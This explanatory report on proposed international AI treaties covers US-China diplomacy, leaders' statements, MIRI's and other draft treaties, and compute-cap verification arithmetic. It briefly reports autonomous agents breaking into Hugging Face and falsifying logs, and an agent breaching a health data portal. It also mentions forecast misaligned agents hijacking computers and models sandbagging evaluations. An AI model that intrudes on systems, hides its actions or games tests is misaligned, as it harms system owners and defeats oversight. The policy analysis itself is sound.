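# International treaties to restrict advanced AI: verification, compliance and the role of national courts

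## What an AI treaty would be, and what governments have agreed so far

An international treaty to restrict advanced AI would be a written agreement in which states accept legal limits on the AI systems that anyone in their territory may build, and some means of checking that the other parties keep to the same limits. It would most resemble the nuclear arms control treaties. As of early December 2026, no such treaty exists. Private groups have drafted several, and twenty-two political leaders have asked for an international institution that could support one. The United States and China, whose companies build the most capable systems, have started to discuss AI risks but have not agreed on any limit.

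### Why national rules might not be enough

People who want a treaty argue that the harms they fear cross national borders. Recent events give them some support. During a safety exercise in July 2026, nearly 700 autonomous agents (AI programs that carry out long tasks on computers without step-by-step instructions) running on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and falsified logs to hide what they had done. VOA, the US government's broadcaster, reported this episode and Australia's later announcement that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. Australian regulators have no authority over how OpenAI, a San Francisco company, trains and tests its models.

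The same accident could be much worse between rivals. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted by AFP in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, pointed out that if agents entered sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, neither government would have a clear way to assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way. Larger harms have so far only been forecast. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, predicted in September that agents with aims their developers did not intend, known as misaligned agents, could within six to twelve months build lasting networks of hijacked computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

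The other half of the argument is that a country that restrains its own companies may hand the lead to a country that does not. Amodei puts the gap between American and Chinese models at rarely more than six to twelve months, as quoted in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026); President Trump claims a lead of at least a year. On either figure, a long pause by one side alone could erase the lead. Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* contrasts the biologists who met at Asilomar in 1975 and held back on new DNA techniques with Boeing, which hid the limitations of its 737 Max under pressure to catch up with Airbus. AI developers, with far more money at stake, look more like Boeing than the biologists.

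A treaty is supposed to change this calculation by making each side's restraint conditional on the other's. But Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, holds that American laboratories at the frontier are the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, according to *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (Frudd, 2026). Someone who thinks the lead itself is the safeguard has little reason to give it up in a treaty, however good the inspections are.

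### The terms

An AI model consists mainly of a very large set of numbers called weights. During training, computers pass enormous amounts of data through the model and repeatedly adjust the weights to improve its outputs. The result is a file, and anyone with a copy of it has the model. Anthropic now trains its sensitive models on isolated groups of computers to make the weights harder to steal, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Running the finished model, whether to answer a question or to steer an agent, is called inference.

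Both activities need compute, which is the computing power of specialised chips. The unit for the size of a training run is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation by a computer. The total follows from four quantities:

$$\text{total FLOP} = \text{chips} \times \text{peak FLOP per second per chip} \times \text{share of peak achieved} \times \text{seconds}$$

Nvidia's H100 chip has a peak of roughly $10^{15}$ FLOP per second at the precision common in training. Ten thousand of them, running at 40% of peak for 100 days, perform about $3.5 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP. A thousand could reach the same total in 1,000 days. If a treaty limits the FLOP in a single training run (a compute cap), an inspector therefore needs to know how long the chips ran, as well as how many there are, to tell whether anyone has broken the cap.

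Verification means checking that the other parties to a treaty comply, using methods that range from satellite pictures to on-site inspections. Defection means breaking the treaty to gain an advantage over those who comply. A government can defect openly, for example by announcing that it no longer accepts the limit, or secretly, for example by training a forbidden model in an undeclared data centre.

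Superintelligence usually means AI that exceeds human ability across most fields, but the Trump administration uses "super intelligence", or SI, for all AI. A US document on "SI incidents" may therefore be about something like a chatbot agent that accessed the wrong server.

### Four documents with the same sentence in them

The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties defines a treaty as a written agreement between states that is governed by international law, whatever its title. Article 26 requires the parties to perform the treaty in good faith, and Article 27 bars a party from using its domestic law to excuse a failure to do so. The United States signed the convention but never ratified it, though it treats much of the content as customary law.

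The effect of a rule that nobody may train a model with more than a stated number of FLOP would depend on the kind of document containing it. In a joint political statement by two presidents, the rule would express an intention that either of them could drop with only some embarrassment. In a voluntary accord, companies would promise a government or each other to follow it, again with no penalty for breaking the promise. A national statute would bind every company in the country, on pain of fines or prison, but it would mostly not apply abroad, and the legislature could repeal it without asking other countries. A treaty would create obligations between states, and each state would then have to make its own companies comply, usually through a further statute called implementing legislation.

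The record up to early December 2026 looks like this when sorted by legal force and by effect on development:

| Measure | Who is involved | Does it bind anyone in law? | Does it restrict development? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding on nuclear command, November 2024 | US and China | No | No; it concerns the use of nuclear weapons |
| AI dialogue and incident channel, September 2026 | US and China | No | No |
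| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, September 2026 | Leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission | No | No; it asks for testing and an international institution |
| White House accord, September 2026 | The US president and six companies | No | No |
| Shenzhen understanding, November 2026 | US and China | No | No; it concerns military operations |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | A bill in the US Congress | Only if Congress enacts it | It would, within the reach of US law |
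| Anthropic's training delay, November 2026 | One company | No | Yes, for as long as the company chooses |

No entry obliges a state to limit AI development. The only entry that currently holds back the training of a model is a company's own decision, which the company can reverse at any time.

### The United States and China

Formal contact between the United States and China on AI began in November 2023, when Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to set up talks between their governments. The Carnegie Endowment (2023) called this outcome modest because neither the form nor the substance of the talks was clear. When delegations met in Geneva in May 2024, the Americans complained about Chinese misuse of AI and the Chinese complained about American restrictions on their industry. The meeting produced no joint text, and no second round followed under Biden.

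In November 2024, Biden and Xi agreed that humans would keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included the point in their published accounts of the meeting. The agreement required little of either side, because neither had admitted to any plan to let a machine launch a missile. According to The Standard's *China US should work together to promote AI development governance Beijing*, it led to little further cooperation before the May 2026 summit, where Trump and Xi agreed to launch an intergovernmental dialogue on AI.

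Economic officials then conducted the dialogue. China's commerce ministry confirmed that the first session was held in September as part of the eighth round of the two countries' trade consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the delegations.

Most later commentary relies on the texts issued around Xi's state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. Each government published its own summary, and ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" to "exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI", with the next exchange "by November 2026". China's State Council called it the AI Dialogue and put the next exchange "in November 2026". These differences are small, and both summaries provide for the governments to "exchange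 views" and for a bilateral communication channel for incidents. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement.

Trump ruled out limits the next day. He told reporters that the United States is "not going to be putting on brakes" and that he would "rather not integrate" with a country it is beating, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

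Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, found it unclear which incidents the incident channel between the two countries would cover and what each side would have to tell the other. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that before the channel can work, each government needs a domestic rule requiring its large AI companies to report serious incidents to it. He said the two governments then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other, and each probably needs technical staff for the job. Analysts disagree about where the threshold should lie. Triolo would include an agent that gains unauthorised access to websites in the other country, while Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down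 a hospital.

Such a channel would still be useful to a later treaty, because parties to any restriction will need a place to raise suspicions before they act on them. But it falls far short of a restriction. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September results may already be close to the most the relationship allows. Chan told AFP before the November summit that an AI arms control treaty is "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

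That summit took place in Shenzhen on 19 November, alongside a meeting of Pacific economies. Bessent had expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. But on 20 November he announced on television that Trump and Xi had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

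This understanding rests on his word and, according to VOA, appears in no written statement from the talks. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, gave a vaguer account, reproduced in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), in which Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to prevent security risks and "ensure that AI remains under human control". The Chinese foreign ministry's account mentions no specific limits on military systems, as the Czech site Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* points out. The same article raises the question of whether it is enough for a commander to approve a whole operation or whether a person must confirm each strike. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. The Vienna Convention's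 definition of a treaty covers only written agreements. The Convention leaves open that an oral agreement may have legal force, but a state that wanted to enforce this one would first have to prove what the two presidents had said.

Trump spoke more warmly of regulation after Shenzhen than before it. He told Fox News that he and Xi both want "moderate regulations for safety purposes", though not if they would "destroy trillions of dollars of value", and he mentioned "joint guardrails" at the White House. In Shenzhen he had declared his opposition to "any form of globalist regulation". These remarks are compatible if he means similar national rules that each country adopts by itself, but they are hard to reconcile with a treaty that gives foreign inspectors access to American data centres. The Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips on 16 November, three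 days before Trump and Xi met.

The Taiwanese news site UDN reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that the next session of the AI dialogue was set for 27 November. As of early December, it is unclear whether the session took place or what came of it. Slow talks on a military agreement to avoid accidents between ships and aircraft suggest that an agreement on AI data centres would not be quick either. China announced in September that the two armed forces would sign a memorandum on crisis communications and crisis prevention. Working groups met in Washington on 2 and 3 November and in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November, but the memorandum was still unfinished when The Korea Times published *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) on 3 December, days before a fourth Trump-Xi meeting of the year was due. The newspaper attributed the slow progress to differing views within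 the US administration.

### The Call for Control and the other governments

The statement that comes closest to asking for a treaty is *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), which Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, published on 21 September with twenty-two signatures. The signatories include the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain, the Netherlands, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa, and the president of the European Commission. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India were not on the list at the launch, but the statement remained open to further leaders.

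The signatories ask companies for safety protocols that include mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation. They ask governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. In the request that matters for a treaty, they ask members of the United Nations to "explore creating" an international body that could set standards, "enable verification" and call governments together once AI models pass certain capability thresholds.

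States would only explore creating the institution, which would call a meeting when a model crossed a threshold. The text contains no cap and no duty to stop. Still, verification makes sense only if there is a commitment to verify, so the signatories have at least accepted that voluntary assurances from companies are not enough. The Netherlands' signature has some practical importance because the Dutch company ASML makes equipment for manufacturing semiconductors, and a treaty that works through chips would need Dutch cooperation. Without the two countries where the leading developers are based, however, the signatories could create an institution but would have very little for it to inspect at home.

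China says it wants the UN to be the main channel for governing AI. A foreign ministry spokesperson stated this on 28 September when asked whether the dialogue with Washington was a sufficient framework for the world, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). In late November, China and the Netherlands issued a joint statement supporting multilateral governance of military AI and a role for the UN, as El Balad's *الصين وهولندا تتفقان على تعزيز التعاون الدولي لتنظيم الاستخدام العسكري للذكاء الاصطناعي* reported. Trump, however, has rejected "globalist" rules, and the two governments on which a treaty depends do not yet agree on where to negotiate it or what limits it should set.

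### The accord and the bill in Washington

On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to maintain internal controls, hire an outside auditor and set up a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding" (NDTV Profit, *Robust Internal Control*, 2026), but it is not legally enforceable. It covers how the companies supervise themselves and does not limit what they may build. Because all six companies are American, it also gives the Chinese government nothing to reciprocate.

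The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, is at the opposite end. If enacted, it would bind companies in a way that none of the diplomatic texts does. Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, argued in November that Congress must pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, and that this "can't wait until 2027". The bill is unlikely to become law while Trump holds to his position, because overriding a veto would take two-thirds majorities in both houses. The United States would also be acting alone, so the objection about the race would apply unless China adopted something similar.

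### Companies that ask for a slowdown

In September Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, with a three-step plan. Outside evaluators would work inside each company with the access of an employee. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, according to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. A treaty would be part of this last step. Amodei's conditions for it are tighter controls on chips for China and better protection against model theft, so that a slowdown does not let China pull ahead. Sam Altman of OpenAI said he agreed on the need for pacing and promised to embed outside evaluators. Elon Musk of xAI wrote that "Dario is right" but did not name a policy.

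Amodei's second essay, of 30 November, is addressed to Congress. He most fears recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build their own successors without human involvement, and he wants a statutory waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a significantly more capable model may help develop the next one. He also proposes that the law slow frontier AI development as a whole. According to UA.News, the law could either limit the compute that companies devote to raising capabilities or forbid them to train and deploy models above a certain level of capability without adequate safeguards. Amodei prefers the second approach, with a regulator setting the thresholds.

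Anthropic has postponed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, though smaller research runs continue. It also bars the use of each new frontier model for capabilities research during the model's first 14 days. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, which illustrates how little one company's restraint slows the field.

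Critics objected to the essay for opposing reasons. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, argued that Amodei gives the state a kill switch without asking who will control the officials who hold it, and that rules suited to companies with many lawyers let incumbents shut out newcomers. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, called the standards "woefully inadequate" and argued that Anthropic's racing induces others to race.

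OpenAI has gone further than Anthropic in asking for an international authority, at least in its published statements. The Decoder's *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"* reports that Altman and the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for an international body that could slow frontier development if necessary. In *Our principles*, OpenAI expects periods when it must work with governments and international agencies on serious safety problems before it proceeds. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were less definite about institutions in a statement they issued a few hours after Amodei's second essay. They propose an adjustable limit on how far a superintelligence may surpass humans. A company would move up one tier of capability at a time, after showing that it had the risks of that tier under control, and the first test would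 be whether people can monitor and understand what the model is doing. UA.News notes that the proposal includes no role for governments and no consequences for violations.

Their proposed limit would also be hard to write into a treaty, because capability is hard to measure consistently. OpenAI suggests using perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. The score depends on which text the tester uses and how the model divides it into pieces, and Pachocki concedes that laboratories calculate it differently, so their figures are hard to compare. Rival governments would need a quantity that each can check in the other's data centres without trusting the other's engineers. Outsiders have a better chance of measuring compute, although it is a cruder measure of danger than capability.

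## What the draft treaties would prohibit

The fullest draft treaty comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group which argues that superintelligence built with present methods would probably end in catastrophe. MIRI has published two versions. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* is on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and the other version is in a longer paper by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Both have fifteen articles and the same limits on training, and both describe many of their numbers as guesses. They differ on who decides and on how much research to forbid.

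### The ban and its thresholds

Article I obliges each party not to develop or deploy superintelligence and to stop anyone in its territory from doing so. Article II defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Inspectors could not check for that ability in a data centre, so in practice the ban depends mainly on the numerical training limits in Article IV. Anyone who breaks those limits without authorisation is presumed to be trying to build superintelligence, and a government caught with a forbidden model could not defend itself by arguing that the model was harmless.

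A company could train a model with less than $10^{22}$ FLOP without telling anyone. It would need permission to use between $10^{22}$ and $10^{24}$ FLOP, and training above $10^{24}$ FLOP would be illegal. The limit for further training of an existing model would be lower, at $10^{23}$ FLOP.

These limits are far below current practice. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about $3 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP to train, and MIRI's *Summary* cites an estimate that about 30 models had been trained with more than $10^{25}$ FLOP by 2025, starting with GPT-4. Ten thousand H100 chips running at 40% of peak would reach the banned level in under three days. Scher and colleagues set the line this low because nobody knows how large a dangerous training run would be, and because better algorithms will let a run of any given size produce a more capable model by the time a treaty takes effect.

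The draft would let people keep the models they have. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had already been trained with more than $10^{24}$ FLOP, and developers have released the weights of many of them, so no government could recall every copy. Existing chatbots could stay in service, but nobody could train a successor on the same scale or heavily retrain an old model.

To get a permit for a run between the two thresholds, a developer must hand over all training code, give supervised access to the data and estimate the total FLOP. An American and a Chinese inspector, both present at the facility, must then approve the run in writing, and the developer may use only techniques on an approved list. A hospital in Brazil that wanted to train a large diagnostic model would need signatures from two foreign governments, unless the treaty's technical body had granted medical projects an exception.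 The online draft is more lenient, since a run is approved if the international agency doesn't respond within 30 days, although the agency can extend the deadline as often as it likes.

### Chips and research

To make the training limits enforceable, Article V covers every group of connected or co-located chips with more computing capacity than 16 H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Owners would keep their chips but would have to house them in declared, monitored facilities. Governments would have to register all such clusters within 120 days.

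The number 16 follows from how long a cheat would need. An H100 performs about $2 \times 10^{15}$ FLOP per second in the 8-bit number format, twice its speed at 16 bits. If 16 unregistered chips ran at half of that peak, they would reach the ban after

$$\frac{10^{24}}{16 \times (2 \times 10^{15}) \times 0.5} \approx 6.3 \times 10^{7}\ \text{seconds},$$

or about two years. A hundred chips would need less than four months. The drawback of a low limit is that small clusters are hard to find. In their own timetable, Scher and colleagues expect to register clusters of 10,000 chips on the first day, clusters of 1,000 by day 10 and clusters of 100 by day 100, but those of 16 only in the second year. The treaty text would therefore set a deadline that its drafters do not expect governments to meet.

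Article VI extends the monitoring to chip factories. A factory that inspectors cannot monitor would have to stop making AI chips, and parties would by default refuse to sell chips or chipmaking equipment to countries outside the treaty. This would give other countries a reason to join, since only members could lawfully obtain new hardware.

Article VIII restricts research, which Scher and colleagues admit is "controversial and normally a bad idea". Their argument for it is arithmetical. They cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year as algorithms improve. After $t$ years, a developer could match what $10^{24}$ FLOP achieves today with only

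$$\frac{10^{24}}{3^{t}}\ \text{FLOP}.$$

After five years, the required compute would be about $4 \times 10^{21}$ operations, which is below the reporting threshold for companies and which 16 H100 chips could perform in three days. The requirement can also fall suddenly. The transformer, the design behind current language models, cut it by a factor of about seven by itself, according to the same estimate. If the trend continued, a cap on compute alone would be effective for only a few years.

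The online draft restricts more research than the version by Scher and colleagues. It covers any improvement to frontier training methods that would raise capability or efficiency, as well as all research into AI paradigms other than machine learning. Scher and colleagues restrict only work that would "significantly" increase capabilities toward superintelligence or "dramatically" cut the compute required, and they expressly permit research on applications such as drug discovery. Both versions also restrict the design of better AI chips and methods for spreading training over many small sites. The technical staff would sort restricted work into a controlled category, which they would monitor, and a banned category, which nobody could fund, publish or teach. The narrower version would hinder fewer scientists, but someone would have to judge in advance whether an improvement will be dramatic,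 which researchers often do not know. The research restrictions also conflict with free-speech law, and it is uncertain whether anyone could check compliance with them.

### Who would decide

The paper gives authority to an Executive Council, which initially consists of the United States and China but can admit other members. The two countries decide by consensus, and either can veto decisions of the Coalition Technical Body, the staff organisation that runs the monitoring. The head of that body can change the FLOP thresholds immediately in an emergency, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it.

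Scher and colleagues start with the United States and China because they lead in AI and because neither could stop the race alone. They estimate that a Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause. If both countries stopped and nobody else did, the next competitor would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. The coalition would therefore recruit nearly every other state by offering access to chips and threatening sanctions. Taiwan, where TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced processors for AI chips, needs a special arrangement because China does not accept it as a state. The draft cites a precedent from nuclear inspections. Taiwan is outside the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty but allows international inspectors into its nuclear facilities under an agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency.

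The online draft would create a body more like the United Nations, an International Superintelligence Agency with a fifteen-seat council. Five seats would go to the permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten to elected states. No member would have a veto. Most decisions would need a simple majority, but exceptions to the training limits would need two-thirds.

The choice of voting rule matters most when China or the United States, the two leading countries, comes under suspicion. A challenge inspection is a short-notice inspection of a site where another party suspects a violation. In the paper's version, it requires consensus on the council, and nothing in the text excludes the suspected country from the vote. China and the United States could therefore each block inspections of their own sites, whereas under majority voting either could be outvoted. The proposed treaty would partly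 make up for this by giving both countries all the information that the technical body collects and having each run its own verification with its own intelligence services. Refusing an inspection would also look bad. But challenge inspections, which are meant to settle suspicions, would still be least effective between these two countries, which have the most reason to distrust each other.

Amendments involve a similar trade-off. In the paper, the United States and China can amend the treaty for everyone, while other parties can only make recommendations. In the online draft, any party can block an amendment by objecting. AI changes quickly enough that parties need a workable way to update a treaty, but most governments will hesitate to sign a text that two others can rewrite. Trump and Xi are more likely to accept the paper's version, and the leaders who signed the Call for Control would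 probably prefer the online one.

### Costs and stages

Scher and colleagues list the agreement's drawbacks. The world would forgo useful AI, the United States would give up its technological lead, inspections could leak secrets, and industry and financial markets would lose money. The agreement would also create some opportunities for authoritarian abuse, because governments would gain registers of chips and powers to track researchers.

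They answer that a race to superintelligence carries a greater risk of tyranny, since it could leave between one and ten people in control of the most powerful technology in existence. This comparison is reasonable for someone who thinks superintelligence is near, but less reassuring to a researcher in an authoritarian country, who would live under the new monitoring powers from the first day. The case for accepting the other drawbacks depends on how likely disaster is. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance of extinction would justify a halt, and many AI researchers put the chance at around that level. Someone who puts it at one in ten thousand would weigh the same drawbacks quite differently.

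They sketch a hypothetical path to the agreement in six stages, and do not expect governments to adopt it in one step. The United States and China would begin by tracking chips and issuing a joint declaration that includes a promise not to strike first with AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. In the second stage, they would open secure channels between officials, exchange confidential annual disclosures about their most consequential AI systems and notify each other before large training runs. Negotiated limits and trials of verification methods would follow, and the full agreement would take effect in the fourth stage. The last two stages are for solving the safety problems and then building superintelligence carefully.

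The incident channel announced in September 2026 resembles one item from the second stage. It still lacks the disclosures and advance notices that would make it useful for arms control, and the first stage's declaration on cyberattacks is also missing.

### Why count operations when the danger is capability

Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what a model can do, because that is what makes it dangerous, and a FLOP count measures it only indirectly. They chose to limit compute because nobody can reliably predict a model's capabilities before training it, whereas a compute limit can stop a training run before the model exists. A compute limit also gives rival governments less to argue about. The 1974 Threshold Test Ban Treaty similarly capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons rather than banning tests of especially destructive weapons.

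If a treaty instead banned any model that could, for example, design a new pathogen, inspectors could not test a model until it existed, and by then someone might have copied the weights. They would need close access to the model, which is among the most valuable secrets a company owns. The parties would have to agree on the tests and keep the questions secret so that nobody could train a model to fail them on purpose. A low score would be weak evidence that a model lacked the ability, because a new way of prompting can make an old model perform far better. Inspectors would also need proof that the company was running the model they had tested, and they would have to repeat the work after each round of further training.

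Safety regulators in other industries have better data for estimating risk. The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that campaigns for an AI treaty, cites the US nuclear regulator's goal that a new reactor's chance of core damage be below one in 10,000 per year. Engineers can estimate that chance from the failure records of pumps and valves, but no comparable record exists for the loss of control over an AI model.

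Compute is also an imperfect measure of danger. A small training run may be dangerous if the algorithm is good enough, while a large one may be harmless, which is why MIRI's draft provides exceptions for self-driving cars and medical technology. A cap on training also does not restrict inference. Scher and colleagues accepted this in 2025 because it was not obvious to them that existing models could advance the creation of superintelligence just by running. They write that if a model could do much of the work of AI research, a treaty would have to control inference too, with more invasive inspections. In the abstract of the conference version, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) still say they believe the proposal would be technically sufficient "if implemented today". Amodei's request for a waiting period before new models help to develop their successors suggests that this belief has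 become harder to defend.

MIRI's draft supplements its compute limits with assessments of capability. Under Article IV, the technical body can pause a permitted run, or a whole class of runs, if monitoring reveals worrying capabilities or behaviour. Under Article XIII, it may test models trained with permission and propose a lower FLOP threshold if they are more capable than expected. An error in these assessments could lead to a needless pause or a badly set threshold, which the parties could correct, but it would not by itself determine whether a country had broken the treaty.

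### Other designs

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposed the same ceiling two years earlier. It prohibits developing AI systems above $10^{24}$ FLOP and requires national regulation from $10^{21}$. Unlike MIRI's treaty, it also prohibits possessing and using systems above the ceiling, including models that already exist, so GPT-4 would have been illegal from the start. It also differs from MIRI's in having no ban on research. To account for better algorithms, the parties would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the thresholds, which Miotti expects to fall over time.

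Miotti's draft treaty has weak points that a negotiator would need to fix. It defines FLOP as 32-bit operations, but developers commonly train in 16-bit or 8-bit formats, so a company could claim that its training run contained hardly any FLOP. MIRI's definition avoids this problem by counting operations in whatever format the developer uses. Miotti's treaty also bans human-level AI regardless of the compute used, which brings back the problem of measuring capability. It does not create the international agency, but only commits the parties to negotiating one. The treaty would enter into force after two ratifications, so it could begin without the United States or China, although it would then restrain very little.

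*A Narrow Path*, from the campaign group ControlAI, is a policy plan rather than a treaty text. In its first phase, countries adopt laws and create institutions that should keep anyone from developing superintelligence for 20 years. International institutions then keep the arrangement from collapsing under rivalry between states, and in the last phase scientists work out how to build powerful AI that stays under human control. Among other conditions, the plan prohibits AIs from improving other AIs. To spare ordinary software, ControlAI limits this rule to systems that developers find through mathematical optimisation. One reader objected that this still covers nearly every useful AI product, including ChatGPT, because training is a form of mathematical optimisation. Another called the rule either too unpopular to adopt or too weak to help. The rule does, however, target the process Amodei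 now fears most, AIs improving other AIs, which a compute cap alone does not address.

The Existential Risk Observatory's *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes a treaty that would let development continue under supervision. Government AI safety institutes would set a compute threshold, and every model above it would undergo audits. The auditors would test the model, examine the developer's information security and assess whether its management takes risk seriously. An international network of these institutes could pause development if it judged the risks unacceptable. Unlike the outside audits in the White House accord, these would be binding. The treaty would restrict development far less than a halt, as long as the audits go well. Its weakness is that "unacceptable" is open to interpretation. An American institute and a Chinese one could examine similar models and reach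 opposite conclusions, and each government would suspect the other of pressuring its auditors.

Other proposals would pool frontier compute in an international organisation. In 2023, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium, which Miotti describes as an organisation that oversees a moratorium on development above a set amount of compute. In a more recent variant, the organisation would hold most frontier compute in a few secure facilities and develop AI there up to thresholds it could adjust. Each member state would keep its own means of monitoring and halting the work. Early decisions would follow the model of the European Coal and Steel Community, which placed the coal and steel industries of six countries under a common authority in the 1950s.

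Pooling offers governments a share in advanced AI, which a halt does not. Both of the other camps object to pooling. *International Agreements on AI Safety* rejects an exemption from its rules for an international laboratory, and Scher and colleagues argue that nobody at a company or an international body yet knows how to align advanced AI with human values.

| Design | What it forbids | Who decides | What inspectors must verify | How long it lasts |
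|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI agreement (Scher and colleagues) | Training above $10^{24}$ FLOP; further training of existing models above $10^{23}$; research that leads toward superintelligence | US and China, by consensus | Location and use of chips; chip production; permitted runs; research | Unlimited, until development is safe |
| Global compute cap (Miotti) | Building, owning or using AI above $10^{24}$ FLOP; human-level AI of any size | The parties at yearly conferences, later an agency | Declared hardware and its use; secret sites; models already in circulation | No end date; an agency may lift the cap |
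| *A Narrow Path* | Superintelligence; AIs that improve other AIs | National governments, then international institutions | Whether developers use AI to build AI | 20 years as a target |
| Audit treaty (Existential Risk Observatory) | Development above a threshold without audits, or during a pause | A network of AI safety institutes | Chip supply; quality and honesty of audits | No fixed halt; pauses depend on risk |
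| Pooled compute | Frontier development outside the shared facilities | An international organisation and its members | Absence of large outside clusters; work inside the facilities | As long as the organisation controls frontier compute |

### What each design asks of inspectors

A flat ban on training runs above a FLOP limit is the simplest rule to verify. If inspectors know how many chips a site has and how long they have run, they can calculate the largest training run that could have taken place there and confirm that a company stayed below the limit without seeing its code. MIRI's agreement allows this kind of check for its upper threshold. Verification is harder in the middle band, where inspectors must read code and compare it with an approved list. The research ban is even harder to verify, because a few people with ordinary computers can work on an algorithm while leaving little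 evidence that satellites could detect.

Miotti's cap avoids that burden at first, but each time the parties lower the threshold to keep pace with better algorithms, smaller clusters can carry out a forbidden run and inspectors have more places to search. The ban on possession is nearly impossible to verify for any model with public weights, since a copy fits on a few storage drives.

Compliance with the rule against AIs that improve other AIs depends on a company's day-to-day work. An engineer who asks a chatbot to fix a bug in the training code may be breaking the rule, and counting chips would not detect it. Audits require less searching for forbidden activity but more trust in the auditors, because an approved run and an unapproved one can look identical from outside the building. *International Agreements on AI Safety* suggests that an international institution might carry out inspections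 to reduce suspicion between states.

Pooling makes violations outside the shared facilities easy to recognise, because any use of a large private cluster for frontier training is a violation. Inside the facilities, members have to make sure that no country steers the work or steals the weights, since a thief would have a finished model without an illegal training run. All of these designs also fail if a country can hide enough chips. This includes the audit treaty, because a developer with a secret data centre would not call the auditors.

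## Finding and counting the chips

How many hidden chips a violator needs depends on how long it can wait. An H100 running at 40% of its 16-bit peak performs about $4 \times 10^{14}$ useful FLOP per second, so a training run at MIRI's proposed ceiling of $10^{24}$ FLOP takes

$$\frac{10^{24}}{4 \times 10^{14}} = 2.5 \times 10^{9}\ \text{chip-seconds} \approx 29{,}000\ \text{chip-days}.$$

A thousand chips would finish in 29 days, and 16 chips would take about five years. At the faster 8-bit rate on which MIRI based its limit, 16 chips would take only two years.

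Drafters can run the same calculation backwards to choose a registration limit. If $C$ is the cap and inspectors expect to find any secret cluster within $T$ seconds, the largest cluster they can afford to leave unregistered is

$$N = \frac{C}{(4 \times 10^{14}) \times T}.$$

For a cap of $10^{24}$ FLOP and a search that takes up to a year, the limit is 79 chips. The limit falls to 16 if the search could take five years. A cap of $10^{27}$, the figure in *A Narrow Path*, would raise the one-year limit to about 79,000 chips, so inspectors would be looking for something the size of a warehouse rather than a cupboard. All of these limits shrink by a factor of 2.5 at 8-bit speeds. They assume that nobody links several unregistered clusters into one training run.

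### Declarations and sales records

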